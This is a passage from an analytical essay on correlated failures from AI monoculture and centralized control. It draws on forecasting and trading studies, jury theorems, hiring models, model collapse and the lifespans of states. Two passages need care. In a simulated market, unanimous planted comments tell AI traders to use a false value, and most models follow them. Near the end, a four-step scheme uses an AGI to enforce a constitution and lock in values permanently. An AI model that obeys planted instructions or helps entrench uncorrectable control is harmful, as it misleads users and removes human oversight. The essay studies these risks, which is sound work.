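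This is only mildly reassuring. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and in early 2023 few people had been using chatbots for more than three months. The forecasters could not have consulted the newer models whose forecasts Spiro used for comparison.

He also found signs that, even before ChatGPT, people tended to make errors on the same topics as the models did, perhaps because the models had learned from what people wrote. The comparison used only five topics, so it is weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, human forecasters would be a less effective backup than the differences between brains and AI models suggest.

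### Traders that read the same news

Ross and colleagues used AI models that traded shares to study what happens when many models act at once and their actions affect one another. Test questions and forecasts cannot show this.

They first asked seven models how much of a share to buy or sell in the same 64 scenarios. Each scenario described the gap between the share's price and its true value, how the price had been moving, how much it fluctuated and what analysts thought. Any model should buy a share that costs $100 and is worth $120, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trading that this gap explained. They then measured how closely the remaining trading matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

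The better two models scored on general tests, the more alike their remaining behaviour was. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from one company, so a customer who buys from several leading suppliers may get less variety than expected.

The remaining behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. By the formula for the variance of an average, averaging any number of such models could not bring this below 0.010, about half the single-model figure. That corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models, so the average of a thousand of them would be only about as steady as the average of two independent ones.

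Some of this similarity may reflect good judgement. Two sensible traders might both be cautious when a price is falling and analysts are worried, and the study counted this as shared behaviour even if caution was the right response. The link with capability is also less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because the pairs came from only seven models and one unusual model would affect six pairs.

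Next, the researchers simulated a market for a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the others were copies of one AI model. When the AI traders had accurate information, having more of them kept the price closer to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap was about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The copies tended to act together, which helped because their information was accurate.

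In the last experiment, every AI trader read the same eight comments in each round, all falsely claiming that the share's stated value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. This time, the price strayed further from the true value as the proportion of AI traders rose. In a market with only AI traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market where everyone traded at random. Only 42–68% of the models' trades, depending on the model, pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were vague and mixed.

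The false comments resembled a real shared source of information, such as a news service or a popular rumour, but they were unusually powerful because they were unanimous, never stopped, and contained instructions. The results therefore partly reflect how readily the models followed instructions. The random traders could not read the comments, and human traders might have believed them too. A real market also has traders who would profit by betting against the mistake, and people who would stop trusting a source that kept being wrong.

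Ross and colleagues also used only one AI model in each simulated market, so they did not test whether a mixture would have resisted the false comments better. Their theory predicts that a mixture would help only partly, because it would remove the similarities that come from sharing a model family but not those from reading the same things. They studied a small set of models, several of them cheap or already old, and left open whether the results apply outside finance.

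Even so, the market experiments are the closest test so far of the trade-off in premise 4. The same tendency to act together made the market more accurate when the information was good and much less accurate when it was bad. How a society should weigh these effects depends on how often its shared information is badly wrong and whether it can recover afterwards. The simulated price could return to normal once the comments stopped, but a hospital that turned away patients for a month because of a false report could not undo the deaths.

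### How far critical services depend on shared AI

Companies already use AI to help run services that people depend on. In US critical infrastructure, they use it to analyse data, manage loads in real time and, more recently, support decisions with systems of several AI agents, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compared this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

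The AI also depends on these services. Data centres need electricity, water and telephone or data lines, so a failure in one of these services could disable the AI used to restore it. Suppose a power company uses AI to decide how to restart its grid after a blackout, and the AI runs in a data centre on the same grid. The data centre's own generators might keep it going for a day or two. If the repairs took longer than that, the company would lose the AI while it still needed it to restart the grid. A second AI supplier would not help if its data centre were on the same grid.

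Nobody has good figures for how many critical services would fail together if one widely used model did. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across whole industries. Insurers have a financial reason to find out, because they usually pay one customer's losses from the premiums of customers who had none, which is harder when many customers have losses at once. Unlike a storm, which damages one region, a flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* lists correlated failures and dependence on a few providers among the risks the insurer considers hardest to measure.

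Companies can at least map which models, data and cloud providers their services depend on, and practise running the most important services without AI. This practice matters because AI may gradually replace the people who could step in. Pendleton and colleagues expect this to leave fewer chances for anyone to intervene in time or reverse course. In July 2024, airlines and hospitals still had technicians who could restart their computers by hand. If a power company dismissed its control-room engineers after ten good years with AI, it might have nobody who could tell which system was wrong when its main AI and a separate backup AI disagreed.

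## Whether one mind can keep the benefits of many

When two AI systems give a power company conflicting advice, its managers learn that at least one of them is wrong. If premise 3 is right, merging minds or centralizing decisions reduces such warnings, because it leaves fewer parts or makes them more alike. But a single system could contain many judges, as an appeal court does, and combine their opinions into one decision. Whether it would then lose anything depends on why several judgements tend to be better than one.

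### Majorities and shared evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about juries that choose between two verdicts by majority vote. If the jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, which is better than half, then a larger jury is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

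For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time, all members of a three-person jury are right in 0.6³, or 21.6%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. This rises to 75% with 11 jurors and 98% with 101. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 jurors is right about 2% of the time.

Larger groups can also do worse when some members are better judges than others. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two of the 60% jurors, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. Someone could use this to argue for handing decisions to one very capable AI.

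Even when a secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, their votes may not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors have heard the same witnesses and learned the same ways of reasoning. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives an example in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror may reason well about the hair and still convict. In this model, adding jurors brings the majority closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, but the jury's chance of being right can't rise above the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

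Suppose that the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and that each juror has a 60% chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. A jury of 101 is then right about 88% of the time, and a jury of ten million is right 90% of the time. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous guilty verdict from ten million jurors would leave a 10% chance that the defendant was innocent, so a court that required 95% certainty could never convict.

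Jurors also talk to each other before they vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who share their sources of information become more alike, but each has more information to draw on, so they "internalise" the group's diversity. Merging minds would make this sharing complete.

Suppose three doctors each run a different test on a patient, and each test is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If each doctor relies on her own test and the majority decides, the decision is right 89.6% of the time. If they share their results first, each doctor can follow the majority of the tests and be right 89.6% of the time on her own. Sharing therefore makes each doctor more accurate and leaves the group's accuracy unchanged, but it raises the chance that all three are wrong about the same patient from 0.8% to 10.4%.

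This loss doesn't matter if the majority's decision is final, because a doctor who disagreed would have made no difference, but it matters a great deal if she could have treated her own patients differently or kept testing until the others changed their minds. For the same reason, it matters a great deal to a civilization that needs some part of itself to survive a mistake and correct it.

### When everyone uses the better algorithm

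Employers can also benefit from judging candidates separately, even though they don't usually vote on whom to hire. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

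Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own rankings that each of two firms will prefer whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Suppose that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under one of their models, in which rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely.

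| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and get 1.236 each. If neither used it, each would get 1.242.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong, whereas using its own ranking would mean assessing the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan compared this to a committee filling two posts. After hiring its first choice, the committee may do better to rank the others again the next day than to hire the runner-up. Their two conditions are that a fresh ranking helps in this way, and that a firm does better when the firm before it chose less accurately, because more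 good candidates are left.

This harm occurs without any shock like a crop disease, so it could continue for years before anyone noticed. It may also be small. It is about half a percent in the table and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the firms' own rankings. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and with certain kinds of error a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) calculates a limit on the loss in hiring markets where firms can take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

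Separate judgement can have a much larger advantage when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which all firms want the best applicants but can only estimate how good each one is. The firms either all use the same estimate (monoculture) or each make their own (polyculture). Under polyculture, as the number of firms grows, applicants above a certain true value become almost certain to get a job, and those below it almost certain not to. Together the firms hire nearly the right people, even if each firm judges badly and none shares what it knows.

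This happens because an applicant needs only one offer, so her highest score decides whether she gets a job. Suppose each firm's error is equally likely to be anything from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. With a thousand firms, almost every applicant will meet one that overrates her by nearly 10 points. Everyone's highest score is then about 10 points too high, so ranking applicants by highest score gives their true order of merit.

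The result holds only if very large errors are rare, with a probability that falls faster than exponentially as the errors get larger, as in a bell curve. Peng and Garg (2024) showed in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that the opposite happens when huge errors are more common. The highest scores then go to the applicants who benefited from the biggest mistakes, and with enough firms, everyone becomes equally likely to get a job, regardless of merit. Independent judges can therefore be collectively wise or foolish depending on the kind of error they make, and nobody knows which kind is typical of decisions about wars or epidemics.

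Monoculture also had advantages for applicants in the 2023 model. Everyone who got a job got it at their favourite firm, because anyone with one offer had offers from every firm. The same number of people went without jobs under both arrangements, because the number of jobs was fixed.

### One system that combines every judgement

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics had made too much of such problems. They noted that real judges are not independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents, and different algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Firms can also stop using a shared algorithm. A firm that learns something its rivals don't know can hire good people they have overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan cited a result that firms free to opt out in this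 way get at least half of the greatest possible total value, and usually much more.

That limit is less reassuring when bad decisions do real damage. Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that if a bad employee can cost a firm more than he brings in, the best arrangement can produce a gain while the shared algorithm produces a loss. In that case, a ratio can't measure how much worse the shared algorithm is.

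Hedden and Raghavan's main reply was that a monoculture can contain a polyculture. One system could run all the separate algorithms and combine their scores in an ensemble. At the very least, it could hire the same people the separate firms would have hired. It might do better, because it could use everyone's information in every decision.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms in the ordinary monoculture shared one estimate of each candidate, while those in the polyculture each made their own. The ensemble gave every firm the average of all the polyculture's estimates. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of firms, both with firms hiring one after another and with all of them hiring at once.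 Firms using the ensemble always hired the best people, followed closely by those in the polyculture and then by those in the ordinary monoculture.

The ensemble did so well because averaging independent estimates across 25 firms reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.5/√25, or 0.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, close to what Ross and colleagues found among AI traders, averaging would reduce the typical error only to 0.36. Correlation would also weaken the polyculture, so it wouldn't give separate firms an advantage over the ensemble, but both would compare less well with one good algorithm.

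Hedden and Raghavan doubted whether such ensembles were practical. One firm may give candidates a personality test while another reads their social media posts, and the designer of a central system may not think doing both is worth the cost. To reproduce the varied judgements of many hiring managers, the system might have to ask each of them about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of building it. A merged mind might avoid this problem because its members' opinions would already be in one place. However, those opinions might differ because the members led separate lives before merging, and the differences could fade.

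The simulation is good evidence that central control need not reduce average accuracy, but weaker evidence about resilience, because nothing in it damaged the program that combined the estimates. Hiring also forces some variety on a shared system. Two firms can't employ the same person, so most firms have to go further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan contrasted this with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. An epidemic warning is more like a film award, because every government can ignore the same warning.

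### Systems that stop learning

Hedden and Raghavan thought the most compelling objection to monoculture was that it may stop exploring. Any system that makes repeated choices can exploit what it knows by taking the option that looks best, or explore by trying one that looks worse but might turn out better. A system that always exploits may never learn that it underrated an option, because it gets no new results from options it doesn't choose.

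Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, though nobody yet knows how good the new one is. A single health service tries the new treatment on five patients and drops it for good if fewer than half recover. It has a 32% chance of dropping the better treatment through bad luck. If ten countries each run such a trial and decide separately, the chance that all ten drop the better treatment is about one in 100,000, and any country that keeps it will collect results that may persuade the others.

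A central health service could reduce its chance of dropping the better treatment to about 6% by treating 50 patients before it decided. Separate decisions also have a drawback. If the new treatment cured only 40% of patients, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the ten countries kept using it after the trial.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated a similar problem in which 1,000 people chose one after another between two options. Everyone began with the same few results for each option and chose the one with the better record. In the monoculture, each person saw all earlier results. In the polyculture, people belonged to separate groups and saw only their own group's results. At the end, all the results taken together failed to identify the better option more often in the monoculture, and failures became rarer as the number of groups increased. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that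 a polyculture is more likely than a monoculture to find the better option if the process goes on long enough.

An ensemble would not solve this problem, because the groups all began with the same information and the monoculture already pools everything they could learn afterwards. The polyculture did better because one group's bad luck with an option didn't discourage the other groups from trying it.

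A single system can explore deliberately instead. One well-known method ranks options by how good they might plausibly be, which favours options the system knows little about. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn experiment by sometimes showing people results that seem less promising. Even if a system doesn't explore deliberately, a few people who ignore its recommendations or like taking risks may provide enough information for everyone.

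People may resist this when a choice matters to them. Someone buying a car doesn't want an inferior one just so later buyers can learn from it. Likewise, patients may object if a government gives them a treatment it believes is worse. Separate countries can try different treatments without asking anyone to make this sacrifice, because each may believe it has chosen the better one.

Hedden and Raghavan also simulated firms that hired from 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds and could see how well everyone's employees performed. Since each candidate could work for only one firm at a time, even a monoculture had to try many of them. The polyculture still made better choices than the monoculture and gave society a more accurate picture of who the best candidates were. An ensemble made better choices than either and gave about as accurate a picture as the polyculture. It did better partly because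 it started with more information. Each firm began with five past results for every candidate, so an ensemble of ten firms began with 50.

### Groups that share less

Research communities can abandon good ideas for a similar reason. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods and learn from their own results and those of certain colleagues. In some conditions, the community was more likely to settle on the better method when its members knew less about one another's results. If everyone hears that the better method had a run of unlucky results early on, they may all abandon it, and then nobody will produce the results that could show it is better. A scientist who hasn't heard may keep using it. But communities that shared less took longer to agree.

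*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) later examined the model under a wider range of conditions. It found that sharing less helped mainly when learning was hard, either because the two methods were almost equally good, there were few scientists, or their experiments were small. On easier problems, sharing everything was just as reliable and faster. The paper therefore advises against reducing communication as a general policy.

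Rare disasters are hard problems in this sense because people have few past cases to learn from, so some separation may help with them. But in an epidemic, more people die when agreement on the right treatment comes slowly. Wu and O’Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warned that the mechanisms that keep a variety of approaches alive can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

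A group can keep a variety of solutions even if its members hide nothing from one another. *Better than Best*, a study of how scientists copy one another, compares adopting the most successful colleague's solution with adopting that of any colleague who is doing better. The second approach gains no more than the first in any single round, but it gains more in the long run because the group doesn't settle on one solution too soon. A merged mind could use the second approach too.

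People solve some problems better by working apart and then combining what they find. Suppose six researchers are looking for a remedy for a new virus, and the best remedy combines two drugs from different lines of work. If all six see every result from the start, they may all copy whoever succeeds first, and nobody will develop the second drug. If they work in two teams of three that meet once a month, each team may develop its own drug before the teams try the two together.

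Teams that never met could not combine their drugs, so partial connection may be better than either full sharing or isolation for a problem like this. But if one drug were enough, waiting for the monthly meeting would only delay telling the other teams about it.

### Models that learn from their own output

AI models increasingly learn from text that other AI models have written. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Knowledge collapse is a related danger for society, in which people and machines end up with a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas.

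Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would resist this collapse better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, so that each copy learned from a different part. The models then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled this text, divided it equally among the models and trained them on it, repeating the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on.

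A single model did best at first because it had learned from all the text, but its average performance was best only over the first three rounds for one type of model and the first two for another. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. The group of 16 began badly because each model had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but it then improved. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, the single model collapsed faster, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

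Hodel and West's explanation was that a model learns little from text that resembles what it already knows, but can still learn from text written by a model with different training. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and AI companies can select their training data carefully, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial systems. The models also wouldn't need separate owners. One company could maintain all 16, but it would choose to keep just one if it looked only at the first two rounds.

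### Keeping dissent real

An ensemble can pool what many judges know and sometimes use it better than they would separately. It still has one rule for combining their judgements, one set of goals, and one place where a fault or an attack can affect every decision.

The rule for combining opinions can determine the outcome even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 engineers are assessing a dam, which is safe only if its rock, concrete and spillway are all sound. Twenty doubt the rock, another twenty the concrete, and another twenty the spillway. If the system takes a majority vote on each part, 80% are satisfied each time and it approves the dam. If it takes a vote on the whole dam instead, 60% say it is unsafe and the system rejects it. Separate regions might use different rules and learn from the results, but a single system has to choose one rule for each decision.

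Adding judges also doesn't protect the program that counts their votes. If 21 independent judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if the program reports the wrong result 1% of the time, the system will be wrong about 1.1% of the time. An attacker who controlled the program could change the result without deceiving any of the judges.

Better forecasts don't correct a bad goal either. If a health system's only aim is to reduce costs, its internal judges may predict costs accurately and never object that patients are dying. The system could include judges with different values, as Bostrom accepted that a singleton could, but it would still need a rule for how much each value counts.

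Internal dissent also helps little if the dissenters all have the same information. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether one set of data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Training again on the same data can help when the mistakes come from random choices during training, but not reliably when the data lack examples a model needs.

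Suppose one patient in a thousand has an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case a hundred models trained on that sample may all miss that form of the disease. A sample of about 4,600 patients would reduce the chance to 1%.

Members of a merged mind who share all their memories could have the same problem, even if they argue freely. In the linked community that wrongly believes its water is safe, a useful dissenter would have to test the water herself. She should also record her result before learning what the others believe, since their confidence might lead her to dismiss a sign of contamination as a testing mistake.

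Dissenters also need the means to act on what they believe. A part of the mind that favours an unpopular treatment can't show that the treatment works without trying it on someone. It would need some resources that the majority couldn't take away, and protection from deletion or retraining. The majority would often have good reason to resent this, because most unpopular ideas are wrong and testing them costs money. Each protection would also make the mind less unified, so it would lose some of the speed and agreement that made merging attractive.

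## Correcting mistakes when there is no outside

The member of the linked community who tests the water may find that nobody believes her result. If there are other towns, she can move to one, and visitors may later notice that her new neighbours are healthier than her old ones. Recovering from a large mistake often requires someone to notice that things are going badly, some people to abandon the bad course, and someone to rebuild. Separate societies can help each other with all of this, but a single mind or government covering the whole world would have no outside help.

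### What limits a bad government now

Bostrom warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." States can go bad too, but he listed several things that limit the damage. A stagnating state may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate. Inventions and discoveries may reach it from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire its people to reform it or overthrow its rulers.

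All of these have happened. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979, less than four years after their takeover, though it did not invade mainly to save Cambodians. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed could watch West German television every evening. These remedies are slow and unreliable, but people living under a bad singleton would have none of them.

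The effect on competition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a bad policy lowers economic growth from 2% a year to 1%. After a century, people are 2.7 times as rich instead of 7.2 times. In a world of many states, they could see the difference by visiting a neighbour without the policy. If the policy applied everywhere, they would know only that they were richer than their great-grandparents, and might consider it a success.

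The other protections disappear for simpler reasons. A singleton can by definition defeat any challenger, so no foreign army could intervene. A family that moves to another province will still have the same rulers. If the singleton bans a line of research, nobody abroad will continue it. People who want a better model have only the past and their imagination, and the government may decide what schools teach about the past.

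Bostrom was describing a bad singleton, and he suggested that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity within itself to reduce the danger. China's central government did something similar in 1980, when it opened Shenzhen and three other coastal areas to foreign investment and market rules. It later extended policies that had worked there to other parts of the country. So a central authority can test policies locally, and it may spread successful ones faster than rival states would.

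However, the Chinese reformers had Hong Kong next door as an outside example, and they could test only what the Communist Party allowed. A government can let one province try a different tax, but it can hardly let a province leave its rule as an experiment. The centre can also end provincial experiments whenever it chooses, so if a good singleton turned bad, its rulers could start by ending them.

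### Whether a world government would rot

A government without rivals might also decline so slowly that nobody could point to the mistake. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggested adding "rot", the tendency of some kinds of system to decay with age and eventually die, to the known drawbacks of global governance. He thought the danger could arise without a formal world government, because policy-makers in different countries increasingly belong to one community and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus on pandemics, finance or nuclear power.

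Large computer programs show how rot can happen. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that used to work separately come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, so programmers make fewer of them. Tidying the program's structure, called "refactoring", helps for a while, but programmers almost always end up replacing the program with one written from scratch.

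Hanson thought that legal codes become tangled in much the same way, and that individual animals, most species, firms and empires also rot. Other systems seem to renew themselves. The biosphere has kept producing new forms of life and spreading into new habitats, and industries with many different firms keep innovating. Industries with only a few firms innovate much less, as do some industries under strict, uniform rules, such as nuclear power.

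He left open what separates the two groups, and therefore which one global governance belongs to. He wondered whether it might be enough to keep such systems very simple and modular, with few parts depending on each other.

His examples suggest that a system without rivals might avoid rot if its parts can fail and be replaced. A biosphere or a competitive industry consists of many units that can die and make room for others, and life has lasted for more than three billion years even though the biosphere has no outside. A world government might stay healthy in the same way if it let its agencies, laws and provincial experiments fail, although the part that decides what to replace would be the hardest to replace.

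The evidence for rot is also mixed. According to the research Hanson cited, a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. He counted firms as rotting because older ones grow more slowly, but a healthy firm can also grow slowly because it has few new customers left to reach, like a bakery that already sells bread to everyone in town.

A central system could also rewrite itself, as programmers rewrite software. When a bank replaces an old program, it can run both versions for a few months and go back to the old one if the new one fails. A world government could try a new constitution in one province first, and a governing machine could test its successor on thousands of past decisions. These would be advantages over most existing governments, which seldom get to test changes this way. But the old system would normally decide whether the new one had passed, and it might reject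 a successor whose decisions differed from its own mistaken ones.

Hanson's example of a legal clean-up had help from outside. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified in the sixth century, and Napoleon adapted the result nearly 1,300 years later, long after Justinian's empire had fallen. The code survived because people in other states had kept copies and used them.

### How long states last

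Hanson later added a note to his post about new evidence that ancient states decayed with time. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) had studied how long premodern states lasted. Their main dataset, MOROS, covered 324 states, and they compared the results with data on 291 societies from another database, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

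Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in living things and failures in machines. For each age, researchers calculate what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. If age makes no difference, the share stays the same, and an empire is as likely to end in its 20th year as in its 200th. An earlier study of 42 empires had found this pattern, but Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Ageing is harsher for humans, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes.

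Environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at others' expense could all explain the rise, but the study did not establish which did. Some ageing societies also seem to recover more slowly. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery took longer than the one before.

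This supports Hanson's claim that states become more fragile, at least for two centuries. The levelling off seems to count against him, because a state that kept weakening should face a steadily rising risk. But it might only show that the states differed in strength. If the weaker ones fell early, the old states in the sample would be unusually strong, and the average risk could stay level even while each survivor grew weaker.

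The early rise may be partly an effect of how the dataset was built. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This rule would tend to leave out conquerors' realms that fell apart when the founder died, so young states may look safer than they were.

An "end" in the data can also mean different things. Kemp, who also worked on the survival study, counted complete collapses, but also changes of dynasty in China and Rome's shift from republic to empire. Some of these look more like a system reorganizing itself than collapsing. Tim Lenton, another member of the team, said that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process."

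Every state in the sample shared the world with others, which could conquer it when it weakened. A world government could decline for centuries without being conquered, so it might last longer and be worse to live in. It would still face internal dangers. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of the Old World, the largest empires did not last correspondingly longer than smaller states. They had few rivals able to invade them, and all fell to internal crises, which in the model result from population growth and a shortage of positions for the elite. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, modelled factions choosing whether to rebel and found that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Both models describe past societies, and a ruler with machine soldiers might have less to fear from a faction.

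Hanson also worried that a world government might work too well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he wrote that existing kinds of government don't seem able to run a whole world, and probably wouldn't last long if they tried. A world futarchy might manage it, and the future could then depend on which goals people gave it. If those goals were to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep residents happy in the meantime, it might be very good at stopping rivals while the culture drifted comfortably towards extinction.

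*Dangers of Competent Governance* predicts that competent government would widen the range of results. Places with bad goals would get worse faster, while places with good goals could do much better than before. The paper says this would be useful in the long run, though the transition might be painful. But the benefit presumably comes from successful places outlasting the others or teaching them something, and a world government would get only one result from that range.

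### Rulers who need no successor

The economist Bryan Caplan examined what would happen if the goals were those of a totalitarian party. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years. Soviet leaders killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin's death, and Mao's death allowed Deng Xiaoping to relax controls and begin moving towards a market economy. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

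Caplan thought succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes, because a regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. While free societies exist, a totalitarian state has to learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, which means exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas that may weaken their faith. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological one.

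One-man rule also makes succession harder because, according to a 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary, such dictators rarely rely on strong and independent people. The commentary adds that Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-Sung quickly got rid of their rivals.

Kim's country, North Korea, is a difficult case for the argument, however. Power there has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, although a much richer and freer state lies just across the border. Its rulers have accepted falling behind and kept most of their people from finding out how far. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, a commentary on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, also doubts that contact with foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system, and suggests that its leaders are simply paranoid. So free neighbours may help bring down some of these regimes, but they can't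 be relied on to.

In 2008 Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He called the figure a guess and repeated it on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower, but lasting forever is a stricter condition than Caplan's.

A ruler who didn't age would need no successor. The effect might be small, because coups, revolts and wars would still remove many dictators. In a statistical model of past leaders, removing the effect of ageing added only about four years to an average rule of around 12. But averages can hide rare cases. A commenter on *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would happen if 2% of dictators could work out how to hold a country for a thousand years. Data on past leaders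 might never reveal that possibility.

Suppose the other 98% ruled for 16 years each. Although the average reign would then be only about 36 years, a line of 35 such rulers would have an even chance of including one who ruled for a thousand years. In a world of many states, the others could wait for that ruler's country to weaken, but under a world government everyone would have to wait for the reign to end.

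A machine could solve the problem of succession more completely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill described one way to do this using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

1. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building all military and police robots so that they obey the constitution.
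3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compared the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. He also thought a future dictator might not need to watch anyone, because the regime could design most new minds to approve of it. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and lock-in* that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, pursue the same values for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

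Hanson was sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book of MacAskill's. He observed that cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values, and that software rots even though it doesn't die of old age. He also doubted that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that stayed fixed while the rest of it changed.

The fourth step of MacAskill's method is a partial answer. Software rots because people keep altering it, and nobody would alter the stored original. But like the resets of Shulman's copied workers, this step would preserve any blind spot in the saved state. Suppose the constitution protected factories making a chemical that later turned out to cause brain damage. A later version might want to amend that clause, and the original could mistake this for a fault in the later version's goals. The procedure would then make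 the regime more durable but less able to correct itself.

### Nowhere else to go

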